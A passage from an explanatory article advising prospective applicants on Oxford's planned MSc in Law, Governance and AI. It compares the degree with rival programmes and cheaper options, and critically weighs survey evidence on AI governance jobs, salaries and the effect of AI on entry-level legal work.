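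Just over 48% of new Oxford graduate students had full or partial funding in 2024–25, according to the University of Oxford's *Fees and funding* page. An MSc applicant's chances are probably much lower, because the figure includes doctoral students, who are more likely to have funding. Oxford's graduate scholarships set the living allowance at the research councils' minimum rate, which was £20,780 in 2025–26. That would cover the lower estimate of living costs but not the upper one.

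UK students may also be able to borrow. The government's master's loan for students from England was at most £12,858 in 2025–26, a little over a third of the MSc's home fee. Offer holders have to declare that they can cover at least the lower estimate of living costs, so a student who hopes to find the money during the year may be unable to take up the place.

### Five other degrees

Cambridge enrolled its first students on a master's in AI ethics and society in October 2021, six years before Oxford expects to start the MSc. Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* describes it as a degree for working professionals, with online classes and week-long stays at a Cambridge college. Students can take Edinburgh's master's in data and AI ethics in person, remotely or both, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *MSc in Data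 and AI Ethics 2025-26 Entry*.

Imperial College London announced its MSc in AI, Economics and Policy on 29 July 2026, about a week before Oxford's announcement. Imperial Business School's *Imperial launches first master’s degree* says the business school and the Department of Computing will teach it jointly. Another Oxford degree, the MSc in Artificial Intelligence for Business, was due to begin in October 2026, according to the university's *Department of Computer Science announces MSc in AI for Business*. Leiden University in the Netherlands offers an advanced master's in law and digital technologies, mainly for people who already have a law degree.

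| Degree | Main disciplines | Technical content | Length and mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, Law, Governance and AI | Law, politics, computational social science | Labs on machine learning and language models, group project | 12 months full-time, in person |
| Cambridge, AI ethics and society | Philosophy, policy, law, design, computer science | Some machine learning | Two years part-time, online with residential weeks |
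| Edinburgh, Data and AI Ethics | Philosophy, law, informatics, innovation studies | Some informatics | One year full-time or two to three part-time, in person or remote |
| Imperial, AI, Economics and Policy | Computing, economics, law, business | Foundation in AI systems and data | Not given at launch |
| Oxford, AI for Business | Computer science, business | At least four courses in machine learning, plus a project | Usually three or four years part-time, with ten teaching weeks in Oxford |
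| Leiden, Law and Digital Technologies | Law | Technology studied mainly through legal problems | One year full-time |

For applicants with a job, the most important difference between the degrees is whether they can keep working while they study. A civil servant in Manchester earning £35,000 would lose £28,700 in take-home pay by spending a year in Oxford, but would keep it by studying part-time. A part-time degree could therefore have a higher fee than the MSc and still be much cheaper overall. Edinburgh's remote option also saves the cost of moving.

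Imperial's degree is the closest rival to Oxford's MSc. It starts at about the same time, mixes technical and legal subjects and prepares students for many of the same jobs, but it teaches economics instead of politics. Someone who wants to investigate whether a technology company is stifling competition would probably learn more at Imperial, where competition and digital markets are central. Oxford looks better for someone who wants to know whether a council's scoring system is lawful, or why a parliament won't ban it. Imperial's computing department is also a full partner in its degree, and students can do an individual research project or an internship. This would suit a future doctoral student better than Oxford's degree, whose outline lists only a group project.

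Imperial was already taking applications by 4 August 2026, according to *Imperial Launches UK's First Master's On AI's Economic & Policy Fallout* (Ethier, 2026). An applicant interested in both degrees should not wait for Oxford to open applications before applying to Imperial.

AI for Business is the most technical degree in the table. Each of its ten courses takes about 150 hours, and the project and dissertation count as two more, so students do about 1,800 hours of work, as much as on a normal full-time master's. They can choose some courses on subjects such as AI governance or machine learning security. But most lawyers and policy officials would not meet the entry requirements, which are a good degree in a related subject such as computer science, or at least two years' professional experience in software security or data engineering.

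Cambridge and Edinburgh give more weight to ethics, which is useful for people who have to decide what their organisation should do when the law leaves it a choice. Edinburgh also lets students leave with a shorter postgraduate certificate or diploma. Neither degree emphasises public law as much as Oxford's does.

Price could still change how the degrees rank. Oxford charges by the module for AI for Business, and Imperial did not give a fee when it announced its degree. A full comparison would add living costs and lost wages to each university's current fee.

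### Imperial's claim to be first

Imperial describes its degree as the UK's first master's to "combine technical AI training with economics, law and governance in a single curriculum". Ethier wrote only that Imperial "billed" it as the first of its kind.

The claim seems to be true only because it includes economics. Cambridge combined machine learning with law and policy in 2021, and Edinburgh teaches informatics with law and philosophy, but neither lists economics as a discipline. Two other British master's degrees cover AI and law. University Compare lists an *Artificial Intelligence, Law and Technology LLM* (Master of Laws), which concentrates on regulation. Masters Compare lists an *MSc Law, Regulation and AI Ethics*, which aims to give legal specialists a proper understanding of AI.

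A university can nearly always call a new degree a first if it describes the degree precisely enough. The headline of Imperial's announcement, however, leaves out most of the qualifications and calls its degree the first to "focus on the economic and policy impact of AI". That is harder to defend, since Cambridge had already been teaching AI policy for years. Cambridge had a similar claim in 2021, when Varsity reported that it was launching the UK's first master's in the responsible use of AI.

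Being first is not much of an advantage to students. Someone considering Cambridge can ask graduates whether employers had heard of the degree and whether the technical teaching was good, but nobody can yet answer those questions about Imperial's degree or the Oxford MSc.

### Cheaper ways into the field

The University of Oxford and UNESCO offer a free online course, "AI, Justice, and Rule of Law". According to Cherwell's *Oxford and UNESCO launch a free global course on AI*, it helps people who work in courts and other legal settings deal with the legal, ethical and human rights problems of AI. The course includes a checklist and draws on guidelines for the use of AI in courts and tribunals. Oxford's Faculty of Law, business school and Blavatnik School of Government helped to create it. It was available in English first, with French and Spanish versions to follow.

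The free course covers accountability and safeguards, which are also central to the MSc's first stream. Taking it before spending £34,850 would be a sensible way for applicants to check whether the subject still interests them after a few weeks. It has no tutorials, supervised project or year with people from other professions, and employers will probably value its free certificate less than an Oxford degree.

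Professional certificates are a middle option. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership organisation for people who work in privacy and related fields, sells the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. Candidates prepare for a single exam, often while working, and pay hundreds of dollars rather than tens of thousands. The certificate may be enough for a privacy lawyer who already knows how to assess risks and negotiate with suppliers to move into AI governance, but a philosophy graduate with no work experience would have a harder time persuading an employer with it alone.

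Fellowships pay the student. GovAI, which left Oxford in 2021, has offered three-month paid fellowships in which people do their own research on AI governance with a supervisor. Someone who wants to work in a research institute would finish with research to show employers. A fellowship is well worth applying for, but there are few places, so applicants can't rely on getting one.

### How many AI governance jobs there are

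Oxford and Imperial both say demand for people with these skills is growing. The best-known survey on the question supports them, but it has serious weaknesses.

*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) describes an IAPP survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. In the survey, 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance, and 23.5% of respondents had difficulty finding qualified AI professionals. Only 10 of 671 said their organisation would need no more AI governance staff in the next 12 months.

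The survey took place in spring 2024, and the report came out in April 2025 (Treasury & Risk, 2025). The answers will be four years old by the time the MSc's first students look for work. More than 600 members took part in a later IAPP survey between April and June 2025, according to the *Organizational Digital Governance Report*. If the IAPP also recruited its 2024 respondents from its members, most of them probably worked in privacy or related fields, for organisations that take such matters seriously. The 77% would then be too high for organisations in general.

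The IAPP also earns money from training, membership and certificates, so it benefits if people believe that employers badly need AI governance staff. Credo AI, its partner in the report, sells AI governance software. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but the most striking number is easy to overinterpret, because people who say their team needs more staff may not have the money to hire anyone. Nurses or teachers would probably give similar answers even in a year of budget cuts.

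Sentinella and colleagues found that privacy teams had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, and IT in 17%. Companies tended to give the work to existing employees first and hire later. Among the seven companies studied in more detail, those with newer programmes often hired managers with experience in an area such as privacy.

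The job market favours privacy lawyers and compliance officers who take the MSc over people who go straight to it from a bachelor's degree. A bank hiring an AI governance manager, for example, might find that a 23-year-old with the MSc knows more about machine learning than a 33-year-old who has spent eight years in its privacy team, but it would already trust the 33-year-old to deal with a regulator.

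There is also some evidence that privacy teams, which usually get the work, are shrinking. ISACA, an association that sells professional certificates, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for *State of Privacy 2026* and found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Different people may have answered in the two years, so the real fall could be smaller. Still, employers can respond to new AI rules by giving existing staff more work instead of hiring. If a survey covers only whether staff need help, that extra work will be counted as demand.

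*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of security chiefs with similarly mixed results. Between 15% and 19% said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. At companies with revenue below $1 billion, the security chief most often had the responsibility, in addition to their other duties. A chief AI officer or head of AI was the most common choice only at companies with revenue of at least $10 billion, where 22% of 73 respondents named one. Dedicated AI governance jobs are therefore likely to be concentrated in very large companies for now.

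Job advertisements are better evidence of demand than opinions, because someone has usually approved the money for the job. Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) reports one governance vacancy for every seven vacancies for people who build AI. Vanta, which sells compliance software, presents this ratio as a shortage of governance staff. It could be one, but nobody has established how many governance staff each builder requires. The ratio also can't show whether governance jobs are increasing. If companies advertised for half as many builders next year and the same number of governance staff, the ratio would double with no increase in governance vacancies.

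Many of the advertisements left out the EU's AI Act, which is odd because it may be the most important law for these jobs. Some employers may not have worked out what they want these people to do. The IAPP is also still trying to define the jobs. On 30 September 2026 it published *AI Governance Skills Framework*, in which Casovan sets out standard roles and asks, among other things, whether every organisation needs an AI governance manager. Graduates of the MSc should also search for vacancies in privacy, risk, compliance and technology policy, because an employer may not call the work "AI governance".

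### What the pay figures show

People who already work in AI governance are well paid. Kanthasamy and Jones, in *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, analysed replies from more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries, collected for the IAPP in March and April 2025. Median pay was $151,800 for people who worked only on AI governance, $123,000 for those who worked only on privacy, and $169,700 for those who did both. For technical AI governance jobs in the technology sector, the median was $221,000.

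The $28,800 gap between AI governance and privacy salaries comes from international averages, which combine countries with very different pay and cover people already in work, many of them experienced. The gap looks large enough to pay for the MSc in five years, but new graduates can't count on it. One who joins a British regulator should expect to earn far less than $151,800. The figures are also getting old, though the IAPP was still using them on 25 November 2026, when it published LaLonde's *Privacy Salary Benchmark*.

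According to the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), a summary of the same survey, people with the IAPP's AI governance certificate earn 26% more than people with no certificate. Kanthasamy and Jones caution that their results don't necessarily prove cause and effect.

Such a gap can appear even if a certificate doesn't raise anyone's pay. Suppose everyone in the field earns $180,000 in America and $100,000 in Europe, with or without a certificate. If 60% of certificate holders work in America but only 30% of the others do, the holders earn $148,000 on average and the others $124,000, a difference of 19%. Seniority could have the same effect, since employers may be more willing to pay for a senior employee's exam.

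The same problem will affect any salary figures that Oxford publishes for the MSc, because people who get into Oxford and can afford £34,850 would often have earned more than average without the degree.

### Laws that create work

Some demand will come from legal requirements rather than employers' enthusiasm. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring large developers of the most advanced AI to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first American state to do this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The MSc's first students should also finish in 2028.

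But the law will probably create very few jobs for them because it covers few companies. If ten developers each needed 20 auditors, there would be 200 jobs worldwide. Many would go to people who can test a model themselves, and graduates from outside the United States might need a visa. The skills auditors need could also change. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois treat each model as a finished object to examine at certain points, while the newest proposals are meant to regulate how fast companies develop AI. An auditor who can check a safety report may not know how to measure the speed of a company's research.

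Laws that cover organisations using AI are likely to create more work than laws that cover only its developers. The EU's AI Act places duties on employers and public bodies as well as technology companies. In the UK, the 2025 Act's safeguards for automated decisions also apply to organisations that use the software. Thousands of organisations may need advice, though many will ask their existing lawyers or data protection officers rather than hire a specialist.

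### AI and the first job

AI could also eliminate some entry-level jobs in law and policy. Trainee lawyers and junior policy analysts have traditionally spent much of their time summarising documents, finding precedents and writing first drafts. Language models now do much of this work in minutes.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the most widely discussed evidence. It used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in this way. The clearest examples were software developers and customer service staff, so the study is only indirect evidence about lawyers and policy analysts. Its data also end in 2025, and AI has since become much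 better at legal research and writing.

If the pattern extends to law and policy, its effect on the MSc's students will depend on their experience. An experienced regulator returning to work would have little to fear, and might even be in more demand, since an employer with fewer juniors might need more people who can judge what the software produces. A 23-year-old would be competing for fewer of the junior jobs that provide that experience. Solicitors surveyed by Oxford's researchers in 2019 and 2020 expected to need training in AI, but a firm can train its existing lawyers without hiring new ones.

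A year at Oxford won't replace that first job, but it could help people compete for it. A graduate who has measured the error rate of a council's software and explained it to the council's lawyers has something concrete to discuss in an interview. This is a good reason to choose a Capstone Project with a partner outside the university.

### Whether a degree like this pays off

No published study seems to show that a master's degree in AI governance raises pay or leads to better decisions. Cambridge's first students should have finished in 2023, but their salaries alone wouldn't show whether the degree raised their pay, because it was designed for people who already had careers. A fair test would compare them with people of similar age, occupation and previous pay who didn't take the degree.

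There is even less evidence about decisions. Sentinella and colleagues report that where a privacy team led AI governance, 67% of respondents were confident their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, a significantly higher share than elsewhere. But privacy professionals may simply have more confidence in privacy teams. Nobody checked whether those organisations did comply or treated people any better.

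An applicant therefore has to decide without knowing the return. The risk is small for a lawyer whose employer will pay the fee and keep the job open, because even a modest benefit would be worth having. It is much larger for someone from overseas who would have to borrow £70,000 and has no particular job in mind. That person would do better to first take the free course, apply for fellowships and talk to a few employers, and to accept a place only with a large scholarship.
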